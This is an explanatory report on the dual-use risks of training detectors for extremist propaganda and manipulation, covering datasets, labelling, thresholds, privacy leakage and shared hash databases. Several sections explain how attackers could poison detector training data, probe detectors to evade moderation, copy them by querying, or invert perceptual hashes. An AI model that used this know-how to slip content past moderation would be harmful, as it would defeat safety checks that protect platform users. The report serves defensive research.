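# Dual-use risks of training classifiers on extremist and manipulative content

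## What a detector is, and how building one can cause harm

A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a text, image, video or chat is to belong to a harmful class. Social media companies use detectors to find terrorist propaganda and hate speech in what their users upload, and AI companies use them on conversations. A guard model is a detector that checks requests to a language model or the model's answers and blocks harmful ones. The requests it blocks include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give an answer its safeguards should have stopped.

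Nearly all detectors learn from examples, and this causes most of the difficulty. A team building a detector for recruitment propaganda needs a lot of it to train on. By the end, the team has a sorted archive of propaganda, often a language model that can write more, and a working detector whose every score reveals a little about what gets past it. Outsiders can steal, reuse or tamper with these. The harm depends on which one they get and on what they could already do without it.

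### What counts as extremist

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* describes extremism as the "promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, overturn liberal democracy, or deliberately create an environment that lets others do either. The definition is still current. Reed (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government was embedding it across departments.

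The government's definition of extremism is hard to build a detector on. The government says most extremist material is legal, so developers can't rely on criminal law to label it. The guidance also directs officials to look first at intention and, where that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances in six months, but a detector usually receives a single post with no information about its author or their past behaviour.

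Scholars define extremism differently again, and the choice of definition affects which documents are flagged. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, had language models check 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training such models, against the government's definition and two scholarly ones. J.M. Berger's is based on hostility between an in-group and an out-group, while Alex Schmid's lists traits such as intolerance and contempt for democracy. Google's Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the government's. Only 153 documents were flagged under both the government's definition and Berger's.

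Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read ten texts per definition, all of which had passed a recheck by another model. Five of the ten texts for the government's definition were extremist, as were three of the ten for Schmid's and two of the ten for Berger's. The others included hate speech with no extremist narrative, four news articles, a text opposing extremism, and four political discussions from outside the Anglo-European world that Mattheis could not classify without knowing more about where they came from. Thirty texts are too few to give the percentages much weight. The kinds of error are more informative, because other researchers have found them too. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) notes that keyword methods may treat a headline about Islamic State hacking a Swedish radio station as extremist, and can make the same mistake with posts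 arguing against jihadists. Such texts use the same vocabulary as extremist content in a different context.

### What counts as manipulative

Manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often distinguish the two by awareness: manipulation influences people without their full understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments that they can come to endorse as their own. But the two mix, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) calls the distinction "hard to sustain in practice". It gives the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits to get a client to exercise. The same coach could also make the client feel a little guilty.

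Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) found that proposed definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A detector given only the text of a message can at best guess at any of these.

A detector can look for manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, used a language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The researchers distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which is a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained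 a cue when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, though both did so more often than static information cards. A detector may therefore be good at finding manipulative cues but provide little information about who was harmed.

### From collection to trained model

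*Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes how a public project carried out the early steps of building a detector by creating COUNTER, a training set of radical posts in English, French and Arabic.

The first step in building a detector is to collect posts. In one case, a contractor used a list of keywords to gather jihadist, far-right and other radical posts from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit, 4chan and sites on the Tor network. The resulting collection brings together material that was scattered and that platforms may since have removed. If it leaks, sympathisers get an archive, and the people who wrote the posts or are named in them lose their privacy. Riabi and colleagues replaced names and other identifying details before releasing their collection.

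Then people label the items. The contractor graded each post on a six-level scale of radicalisation and a five-level scale of how strongly it called for action. Labels like these make a collection more useful for training a detector, but they also help a propagandist find the most rousing items. Labelling can also harm the labellers, and the team offered psychological support to the two linguists who regraded the English and French posts.

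The linguists' work shows how uncertain the labels are. Riabi and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For radicalisation it was 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English; for calls to action, 0.43 and 0.13. This uncertainty carries over to detectors trained on the labels. A detector trained on the contractor's French labels had a macro-F1 score of 65.65 out of 100 when the team tested it against more of the contractor's labels, and 52.57 against a majority vote of annotators. (Macro-F1 penalises both misses and false flags and averages over the classes.) The model had partly learned the contractor's personal judgments.

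Real examples are scarce, so many teams add synthetic harmful data, which are examples written by a model or by paid writers. A generator is a language model that somebody has built or prompted to write such examples. Teams also use them for red-teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its failures. To test a detector for bias, Riabi and colleagues had a model write radical posts in the voices of invented people of different ages, incomes and backgrounds. The model's makers had deliberately left out the usual safety training. A generator like this can still be used to write propaganda after the project ends. In this case the model was open-weight, which means that anyone can download, change and run its parameters, and nobody can withdraw it. Because propagandists could already get the model, the project's uplift, meaning what it added to what a person could already do by other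 means, was probably small. The uplift could be larger when a company trains a better generator on a private archive.

Training adjusts the detector's parameters, or weights, until its scores match the labels. Someone who steals the weights can privately test material against the detector as often as they like, and may be able to recover some of the training data. Poisoning also takes effect during training. An attacker plants examples in the data so that the finished detector makes the errors the attacker wants.

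### Choosing a threshold

A detector's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as too high. A video detector from 2018 shows why the choice of threshold matters. The Home office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned it from ASI Data Science, a London company now called Faculty, to recognise propaganda videos made by Islamic State, or Daesh. The developers trained it on more than 1,000 of these videos. The technology is old, but they published unusually clear figures, and the arithmetic still applies.

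Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) describes a detector that gave each file a probability of being extremist. Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Instead of the false positive rate, Faculty reports the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that pass. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer harmless items but misses more propaganda. To be useful, a detector has to do better than one that assigns scores at random, which at a threshold of 0.7 would catch 30% of the propaganda and pass 70% of everything else.

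Faculty tested the detector on about 100,000 files that it had not used in training and chose a threshold that caught 94% of the propaganda and wrongly flagged 0.005% of the harmless files. On a site with 5 million uploads a day, that would mean 250 false flags, which Faculty considered few enough for one analyst to check.

The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the press release that announced the tool, described the result less carefully, calling the 99.995% "accuracy" and stating that only 50 out of a million random videos would need human review. The Home Office and ASI later admitted to Channel 4, the British broadcaster, that this was wrong. The 50 are only the videos flagged by mistake, and reviewers cannot find them without checking everything the detector flags. That total depends on how much propaganda people upload.

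This is the base-rate problem. If *p* is the share of uploads that really are propaganda, then

share of flags that are right = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose 100 of the 5 million uploads are propaganda. The detector catches 94 of them and wrongly flags 250 others, so 94 flags out of 344, about 27%, are right. Nearly three in four point at somebody innocent, although the detector passes 99.995% of harmless videos. The same detector looks very different on other days:

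| Propaganda videos among 5 million uploads | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 250 | 4% |
| 100 | 94 | 250 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 250 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 250 | 97% |

The estimate of 250 false flags a day is uncertain. If nearly all the test files were harmless, the 0.005% rate comes from about five mistakes, and with so few, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 80 to 580 a day. Faculty also chose the threshold using the same files that produced the published rates, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

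A bigger worry is whose videos get wrongly flagged. The published rate describes random videos, most of which look nothing like Islamic State propaganda. When Channel 4 asked whether the tool would flag footage of the Syrian war more often, John Gibson of ASI said he did not know, though the company had trained the model hard to avoid it. YouTube's software had already deleted research videos belonging to Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, because it misclassified them as extremist material. If errors are concentrated among journalists and people who document war crimes, a tool can do real damage even when its average error rate is tiny.

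### Deployment, retraining and secrecy

Once a detector is running, its scores and decisions can expose its weaknesses. Anyone who can post videos and see whether they stay up can, after enough attempts, work out roughly what the detector misses. More platforms may soon run detectors that can be probed this way. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposed in 2025 that certain larger services assess automated detection of fraud and some other illegal behaviour and adopt it where suitable. Ofcom also proposed that services check uploads against perceptual hashes of known terrorist images and videos. These hashes are short fingerprints that change little when someone slightly alters a file.

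Detectors become less accurate as extremists change their language and causes, so operators retrain them on newer material. This enlarges the collection and gives an attacker another chance to plant data in it.

The Home Office and ASI withheld most of the documentation for their detector. Faculty's account describes the general approach and the test results but leaves out the features the detector relied on. Channel 4 reported that this was to stop terrorists from decoding the software. Business Insider reported that the developers told some news outlets how it worked and asked them not to print the details. The Home Office also planned to share the methodology with smaller companies, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

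Nawaz, in *Online Extremism* (2018), complained that the Home Office had revealed neither the training data nor the criteria for labelling a video as a target. Without those, outsiders could not settle the question about Syrian footage that ASI was unable to answer.

### Dual use

European Union export law defines dual-use goods as those with both civilian and military applications, which fits a collection of propaganda badly. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) offers a more suitable definition for language technology: the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent. For detectors, this means using the collection, labels, generator, weights, scores or documentation to spread propaganda, manipulate people, evade moderation or persecute someone. The definition excludes unintended harms, so the wrongful deletion of Higgins's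 videos would not count, however serious it was. It is also unclear whether the definition covers governments, because it sets aside "sanction", meaning harm that those in power regard as justified. A state that turns a detector on its critics would surely describe its actions that way, so excluding that case here would make little sense.

Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed researchers in the field in 2022. Of the 48 who finished the questionnaire, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, respondents most often said they did nothing. People who complete a survey on misuse are probably more worried about it than their colleagues are.

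Damage to the defender's own system is a separate problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by whether the attacker wants to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information from it. Poisoning a detector, or disguising a video so that it passes, makes the detector fail without anyone reusing what the team built. Some attacks do both kinds of harm. For example, an outsider who copies a detector by querying it has attacked the defender's system and also gained a tool. The two problems still need different defences. A locked archive keeps propaganda away from people who would reuse it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from posting poisoned examples on a public forum for the team to collect.

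## Collections of real extremist and manipulative material

Restricting access to an archive protects people less when outsiders can find similar material elsewhere, and terrorist propaganda isn't hard to find. In *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms find and remove such material, reports identifying more than 10,000 web addresses carrying it in 30 days. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred 17,298 links on 40 platforms for review in a single operation against audio propaganda, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol flags 17,000 terrorist propaganda links in largest audio crackdown*. Most of the extra harm from a leaked collection must therefore come from what its builders added: their choice of items, labels, notes on coded language, or the details they kept about the people who wrote the posts.

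### A verified archive

Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* (2022) describes the organisation's Terrorist Content Analytics Platform as the world's largest database of verified terrorist content. The organisation launched it in November 2020 with support from Public Safety Canada, a government department, and fills it in real time from verified terrorist channels on messaging apps. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform*, AI models and open-source intelligence specialists check and classify the files, and the archive is open to platforms and researchers.

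Tech Against Terrorism says the archive holds 53,990 files, which have enabled it to hash 213,512 pieces of content. The figure is undated and was already online in July 2025, so the archive may well be bigger now. It is still small compared with databases of child sexual abuse material, which often hold millions of hashes. The organisation says this is because terrorist groups release material irregularly and through channels they control, and because context often determines whether a file breaks the law or a platform's rules. Somebody therefore has to check the material, and a sympathiser who obtained the archive would also benefit from that work.

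### How researchers choose and label

Academic collections tend to be less systematic. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies of extremism, radicalisation and hate speech detection from 2015 to 2021. Researchers mostly used Twitter because its official tools made data easy to get. Some paid people to label posts one by one. Others took shortcuts, such as grouping posts by thread or by links to a suspended extremist account, or using manifestos and Islamic State magazines as the standard for extremist language. Of the 13 studies specifically on extremism, ten covered Islamic extremist movements and only five covered the far right. Detectors trained on such data would have been poorly suited to recognising the extremism behind much of the violence of those years.

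Labels can also go beyond what the text supports. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) uses 839 anonymised quotes, which three raters from one team sorted into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". It defines these as kinds of people. A terrorist, for example, is a criminal with an ideological motive who is willing to kill or harm civilians. It is hard to see how a rater could establish that from a quote. Only 28 quotes were labelled "terrorist", so each one makes up 3.6% of the examples from which a detector could learn that class.

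COUNTER, Riabi and colleagues' set of radical posts, is bigger and more carefully built. It has 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic. The English and French posts are mostly far-right, and the Arabic posts are mostly jihadist. Annotators graded each post and marked the names in it, more than 18,000 in total. The team also kept each post's date and information about how users interacted with it, where available.

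When the annotators replaced identifying details, they left well-known public figures and events alone, because a model may already have useful information about them. They made 1,615 replacements in English, 649 in French and 130 in Arabic. They had worked through only 1,500 of the 2,499 Arabic items. The team then trained detectors on the original and the altered text and got comparable results. This suggests that a team building such a collection can remove a lot of personal data without causing its detectors to miss more propaganda.

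### Forums and their coded language

A detector trained on plenty of posts can still fail because the writers use words that outsiders don't understand. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied this in-group language, or cryptolect, on the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. They copied all 19.4 million public posts made on the two forums up to November 2024.

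To find the coded words, the researchers used a statistical method to pick the 3,050 words on each forum whose usage looked most specific to the group. A doctoral researcher in sociology then read each word alongside ten posts containing it, and judged whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make one more likely to expect that they belonged to the community. The experts confirmed 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. One weakness is that only one expert judged each full list. In trials on 50 words, however, the experts agreed well with one of the authors (Cohen's kappa, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.76 and 0.79).

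The team tested eight models on six tasks. Seven were general-purpose chat models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Mixtral. The team used these to classify whether a word was in-group language and to find the in-group words in a post, and also used Llama 3.3 to explain what words meant. The eighth, XLM-T, is a smaller model that converts text into numbers for a classifier. The team used it for COUNTER's two grading tasks and for detecting hate speech.

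The scores are F1 scores. If precision *P* is the share of flags that are right and recall *R* is the true positive rate, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which is high only when both are high. Because macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, a detector that ignores a rare class, such as outright calls for violence, loses as much as one that ignores a common class.

Llama 3.3 was best at recognising coded words, with an F1 of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. Spelling explains much of the gap, since 570 of the Incels words contain one of seven stock word-parts. Without those words, the best Incels score drops to 71.0. Given only the word and a definition of in-group language, Llama explained 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With full instructions and ten example posts, it correctly explained 90.3% of the Incels words and 73.5% of the Stormfront words. The Stormfront figure is probably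 lower because its members like acronyms and symbols, which context does little to explain. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

The researchers then continued XLM-T's training on about 9 million posts from each forum by hiding words and having the model guess them. After that, they fine-tuned it on COUNTER's English posts. The table gives macro-F1 scores averaged over five runs.

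| Extra forum text | Call for action | Radicalisation level | Radicalisation level, with ideology as a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

The paper's headline gains are both for radicalisation level. Using both forums raised the score by 3.6 points, and using Incels posts while also training the model to predict each post's ideology raised it by 5.2 points. For calls to action, the largest gain in any set-up was 4.4 points, and Stormfront text alone slightly lowered the score. French scores rose less, which is unsurprising because the forums are almost entirely in English.

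Surprisingly, posts by incels helped a detector grade mostly jihadist and far-right text. De Kock and colleagues suggest that radical communities share subtle habits of language. But they report no version of the model trained on the same amount of ordinary forum talk, so some of the gain may come simply from more training on informal English. That seems less likely because XLM-T had already been trained on 200 million tweets. Subject matter also seems to affect the results, since in the hate speech test Stormfront text helped with anti-immigrant posts and Incels text with misogynist ones. The missing comparison matters because a team that could get the same gain from harmless posts would have little reason to copy an entire extremist forum.

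### What manipulation datasets record

Manipulation has no equivalent of Stormfront, so researchers have to look for it in other kinds of conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip*, a set of 4,000 labelled dialogues, by searching a public corpus of film dialogue with 175 key phrases and a classifier. Finding candidates was difficult. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 on only 464 of the 1,378 dialogues it had flagged as manipulative.

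Three students labelled each dialogue. They recorded whether it contained manipulation, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used, and which of five vulnerabilities in the victim the manipulator targeted. Their agreement on whether a dialogue contained manipulation was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. At least two students agreed on a technique in only 54% of the dialogues, and on a vulnerability in 18%.

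Scriptwriters exaggerate, and later projects have tried to use more realistic conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) takes its conversations from reality shows, where several people may manipulate each other at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) has 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews and everyday activities. *CLAIM* (2025) uses courtroom exchanges, and a model must identify the main manipulator as well as the techniques. Reality television and court hearings are not typical conversation either, because the participants know they have an audience.

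Political manipulation is easier to collect because it is public. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) describes a competition to detect it in more than 9,500 Telegram texts, which are labeled for ten techniques and marked to show the exact manipulative passages. Of these texts, 68% are manipulative, which is presumably far above the rate in most places where a detector would be used. *SWARM* (2026) is a multilingual set of documents returned by search engines, labeled more narrowly by whether they support a Russian propaganda narrative. The paper states that the label is not a judgment of the author's personal views.

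The collection with the most detailed labels, *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), contains no real conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote scenes in which somebody tries to influence a teenager, and people edited 563 of the texts to sound more natural. Teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts labelled the final 1,021 texts. They recorded the technique, the influencer's apparent intention and how clear it was, the likely consequences and their severity, how strongly the target resisted, and whether the target gave in.

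The researchers told DeepSeek whether the target would yield before it wrote each scene. A label of "yielded" therefore reflects those instructions and DeepSeek's idea of a teenager, and doesn't show what works on real teenagers. MentalManip has much the same limitation, since a screenwriter decided which characters would be manipulated and how.

### What a leak would add

Selection is most useful where the material is rare, and it appears to be very rare in ordinary web text. Nikolaev and Mattheis sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, and estimate that about 100 of them, or one in 2,000, contain extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't code would still include 2.5 million with such content, or 250,000 if the researchers overcounted tenfold.

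The one-in-2,000 figure is rough because it depends on the 30 flagged texts that Mattheis read. Ten were extremist and six were only hate speech, so the rate for extremist narratives alone would be closer to one in 3,000. With so small a sample, real hits could make up anywhere from about 36% to 70% of the flagged documents, or roughly 80 to 150 of them. The researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound because they had no good way to find texts that the first model missed. Dolma is in English, and other companies' training data may differ.

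None of the 30 texts was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis think this may be because platforms remove jihadist material more strictly, using official lists of banned groups. If they are right, a leaked archive of jihadist files would add more to what is already available than a leaked archive of far-right posts would.

Two documents in the sample came from an investigative archive of leaked Discord chats from extremist communities. Somebody had put the chats online for others to examine, and a web crawler copied them into the training data. A research collection that leaks onto the open web could also end up in training data, and its owners would have no practical way to delete every copy.

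The posts in *IYKYK* are much less selectively chosen. They come from two public forums, including Stormfront, which anyone can visit directly. A leaked copy would mainly make the posts more convenient to read and keep them available if a forum closed.

COUNTER's grades would give a propagandist a poor guide to the most rousing English posts, since the two linguists agreed on calls to action only a little more often than chance would predict. Picking the most shared posts would probably work as well. Labels may be more useful for testing material against, and *SWARM* warns that its labels could help somebody tune content to evade detection. MentalManip's vulnerability labels are less dangerous than they sound. A manipulator could look up lines aimed at a particular weakness, but fewer than 750 of the film dialogues have such a label, and any capable chatbot can write a new line to suit a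 real victim.

Glossaries of coded terms add limited risk. Forum members already know the words, but a newcomer or an impostor could use a list to pass as a member, and members could see which words researchers had recognised and switch to others. However, Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, correctly explained nine in ten of the Incels terms from ten posts each. Because the posts are public, anyone could use the model to produce most of a glossary in an afternoon.

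Personal data is the more serious problem, at least for collections copied from open forums. *IYKYK* includes the user ID, thread and date of every post, and covers about 114,000 accounts, with Stormfront posts going back to 2001. Users post under pseudonyms and the forums discourage sharing personal details, but de Kock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that no one shared any. A single searchable file makes it much easier to follow an account over many years and match a stray detail to the real name of its owner, who may have left the movement long ago.

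Better research may increase the privacy risk. In *Pathways to Radicalisation*, Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) argue that studying single posts misses most of what matters, and that researchers should follow how users change over time, whom they talk to and where they move between platforms. They also recommend collecting no more data than necessary. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict. A dataset that tracks one person's views across several sites for years is close to a dossier, and replacing the username won't disguise somebody whose posts are distinctive enough. Researchers who follow the first recommendation will have to accept a greater risk from leaks, or find a way to study people's histories without storing them all in one place.

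### What a trained detector can reveal

Even if the collection never leaks, the detector may give some of it away. Models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so their scores on those examples tend to be more confident. Membership inference exploits the difference. An attacker who already has a post wants to know whether it was in the training data. They submit it, note the score, and compare this with the scores from similar detectors that they have trained themselves, some with the post and some without. The comparison comes down to a ratio:

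Λ = Pr(score | the post was in the training data) / Pr(score | it was not)

The higher Λ is, the stronger the evidence that the detector trained on the post.

Base rates limit attempts to identify training posts, just as they limit the detector itself. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 posts, of which 100 were in the training data, with a method that catches 20% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The method flags 20 posts correctly and 99 wrongly, so only 17% of the flagged posts were in the training data. An attack is dangerous only if it catches a fair number of posts at a very low false positive rate, and average accuracy may not show whether it does.

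Finding out whether a post was in the training data is mostly not useful for *IYKYK*, because the paper states that the researchers took every public post up to a certain date. It can be more useful when the posts come from a private channel. If a detector was plainly trained on messages from such a channel, the channel's administrators learn that somebody is watching. An outsider who has a person's old post could also learn that it ended up in a collection of radical material.

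Reconstruction goes further, since the attacker recovers text they did not have. An ordinary detector is a poor source because each query returns only one or a few scores. An attacker can search for inputs that raise the score, but this is more likely to produce a jumble of typical words than anyone's actual post. XLM-T is more exposed after its forum training, because it was trained to predict missing words in the forum's posts. If its developers release the part of the model that predicts words, someone who has most of a post could use it to predict a missing name. A chat model that writes whole passages is even more exposed, and Nikolaev and Mattheis worry that such models memorise extremist texts word for word.

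Neither the COUNTER paper nor *IYKYK* reports a membership inference or reconstruction test in its main text, so neither gives a measured leakage rate for a detector trained on extremist posts. There is some reason for concern about COUNTER in particular, because each English detector was trained on only about 1,850 posts (a 70% split), and large models can memorise a set that small. Riabi and colleagues did replace the names beforehand, so a memorised post would at least expose less.

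Talat and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays with its owners, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Both protect the posts during training, but the finished model can still behave differently on posts it was trained on. Differential privacy limits that difference by adding noise during training, so that no single example can change the model much. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and accuracy tends to drop most for rare classes, which in a collection like COUNTER may include the most dangerous posts.

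## Shared digital fingerprints of terrorist content

Platforms can help each other find terrorist material without exchanging copies of it. When one company removes a propaganda video, it can share a hash of the file, which other companies can use to search their own sites for matches. Facebook explained in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) that a hash is short, easy to share, and enough to tell whether two files match without the original. If companies shared the files instead, each recipient would have another archive to protect.

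### How matching works

Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, finds only exact copies, because any change to the file produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash can also find compressed or lightly edited copies, because those changes barely alter the hash. Perceptual hashes include Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ for images, and TMK for video. A similar method compares the text of PDFs, such as attackers' manifestos.

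To compare two perceptual hashes, software counts the positions where their bits differ. This is the Hamming distance, often given as a share of the hash's length:

distance = number of differing bits / total number of bits

Suppose a known propaganda image has the hash 10110100 and a new upload has 10010110. They differ in the third and seventh positions, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25. If the platform flags uploads that differ by two bits or fewer, it flags this one and sends it to a human reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the platform's rules.

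Eight bits are far too few in practice. Of the 256 possible hashes, 37 lie within two bits of any given one, so about one random upload in seven would match it. PDQ hashes have 256 bits and PhotoDNA hashes have 1,152. If the bits were random, two PDQ hashes would almost never differ in 10% or less of their bits.

Real pictures aren't random, though. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash from Apple. Random hashes of that length would produce a matching pair after about 280 trillion tries, but they found several matching pairs among about 65,000 pictures of human faces. Different propaganda images that reuse the same flag and layout may also produce matching hashes.

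Platforms therefore have to choose the cut-off carefully. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of the bits (up to about 25 for PDQ), while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30% (more than 76 for PDQ). A cut-off nearer 30% catches more altered copies but sends reviewers more harmless files.

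### The GIFCT database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit, began in 2017 with four member companies and had 39 at the end of 2025. It runs a shared hash database, which is much larger than the separate list that Tech Against Terrorism makes from its archive. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of that year, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average because GIFCT (2022) groups files that look identical or nearly identical to the human eye as one item.

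About 92% of the hashes have a label for the behaviour in the material. Three quarters of these are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. About 13% of all hashes have a label for a particular attack.

Companies can also add an ideology label, but only 7% of hashes had one at the end of 2023, according to GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2024). A year earlier, when hardly any hashes were labeled, 97% of the labels were for Islamist extremism. GIFCT explains that the database at first accepted only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It now also accepts footage made by attackers, manifestos and branded publications, but it probably still covers jihadist propaganda better than far-right propaganda, as academic collections do.

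Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT lists 23 services that are connected or being connected, including Facebook, YouTube and Discord. Governments have no access. In 2022, GIFCT withdrew access from five companies that had used the database without becoming members.

These restrictions matter because a propagandist with a stolen copy could check privately which files the platforms already recognised. But they also shut out some of the platforms that need the hashes most. Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights, pointed out that the "highest risk" companies would also benefit most from joining. One compromise is to let companies look up hashes without copying the whole list. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*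 (2025) suggests preventing bulk downloads and automatically flagging unusual behaviour.

### Counting the Christchurch hashes

On 15 March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. At the end of 2025, the database held 90,772 hashes labelled for that attack. The figure gives some idea of how many versions of one video people can make by trimming, captioning and re-encoding it, though the actual number is probably much smaller.

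A single version can have more than one hash because companies use several hashing methods, and copies that look the same to a person can have different hashes. At the database's average of six hashes per item, the Christchurch label would cover about 15,000 items, though a heavily copied video may be far from average. The label applies to material the attacker produced, which may include still images as well as the video, but not to bystanders' footage.

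The counts also depend on how companies maintain the database. The 2022 figures below are estimates from the percentages GIFCT published that year.

| Attack | Hashes in 2022 | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India (2022) | about 215,000 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand (2019) | about 92,000 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US (2022) | about 70,000 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany (2019) | about 33,000 | 32,258 |

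The Christchurch total has barely changed. The total for Udaipur, where two attackers released a video of a killing, has fallen by almost half, so companies must have removed or relabelled many of those hashes. Some attacks produce very few hashes in the first place. The database has three for a livestreamed shooting in Louisville in 2023, but 6,652 for a stabbing near Moscow only two weeks before the end of 2025.

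### Can someone reverse a hash?

GIFCT states that a hash "cannot be reverse-engineered to recreate the content", but in one passage of its 2023 report it described reverse-engineering only as "extremely difficult". Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, acknowledged signs that AI could reverse some hashes.

The statement is reasonable for cryptographic hashes, which reveal nothing useful about what a picture looks like. But a perceptual hash has to preserve some of the picture's structure, or it couldn't match similar pictures. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a picture a model could rebuild from its perceptual hash. They trained an image generator on 1,000 photos of celebrities paired with their hashes, then had it reconstruct photos of other celebrities from their hashes alone.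 Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015.

They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, a simpler method. The reconstructions often got the hair colour, hair length and face shape right, along with something of the background. To score them, the researchers hashed each reconstruction and its original and measured the share of bits that agreed. They repeated this with three of the hash functions, and the averages depend heavily on which one they used:

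| Hash the model started from | Agreement by aHash | Agreement by PDQ | Agreement by NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Two unrelated random hashes would agree on about half their bits by chance, but Hawkes and colleagues interpret 50% agreement as recovering half of the image's features. By PDQ's own measure, the reconstructions from PDQ hashes are barely better than chance. A picture of an average face would probably also score above 50%, because the photos all show faces in similar positions, and the scores include no such comparison.

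Madden and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained a different model on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of photographs, using hashes from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. The model had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, which are the longest, and the reconstructed faces weren't good enough to identify anyone. It failed with the varied photographs, even though the researchers had made the task easier by converting them to black and white.

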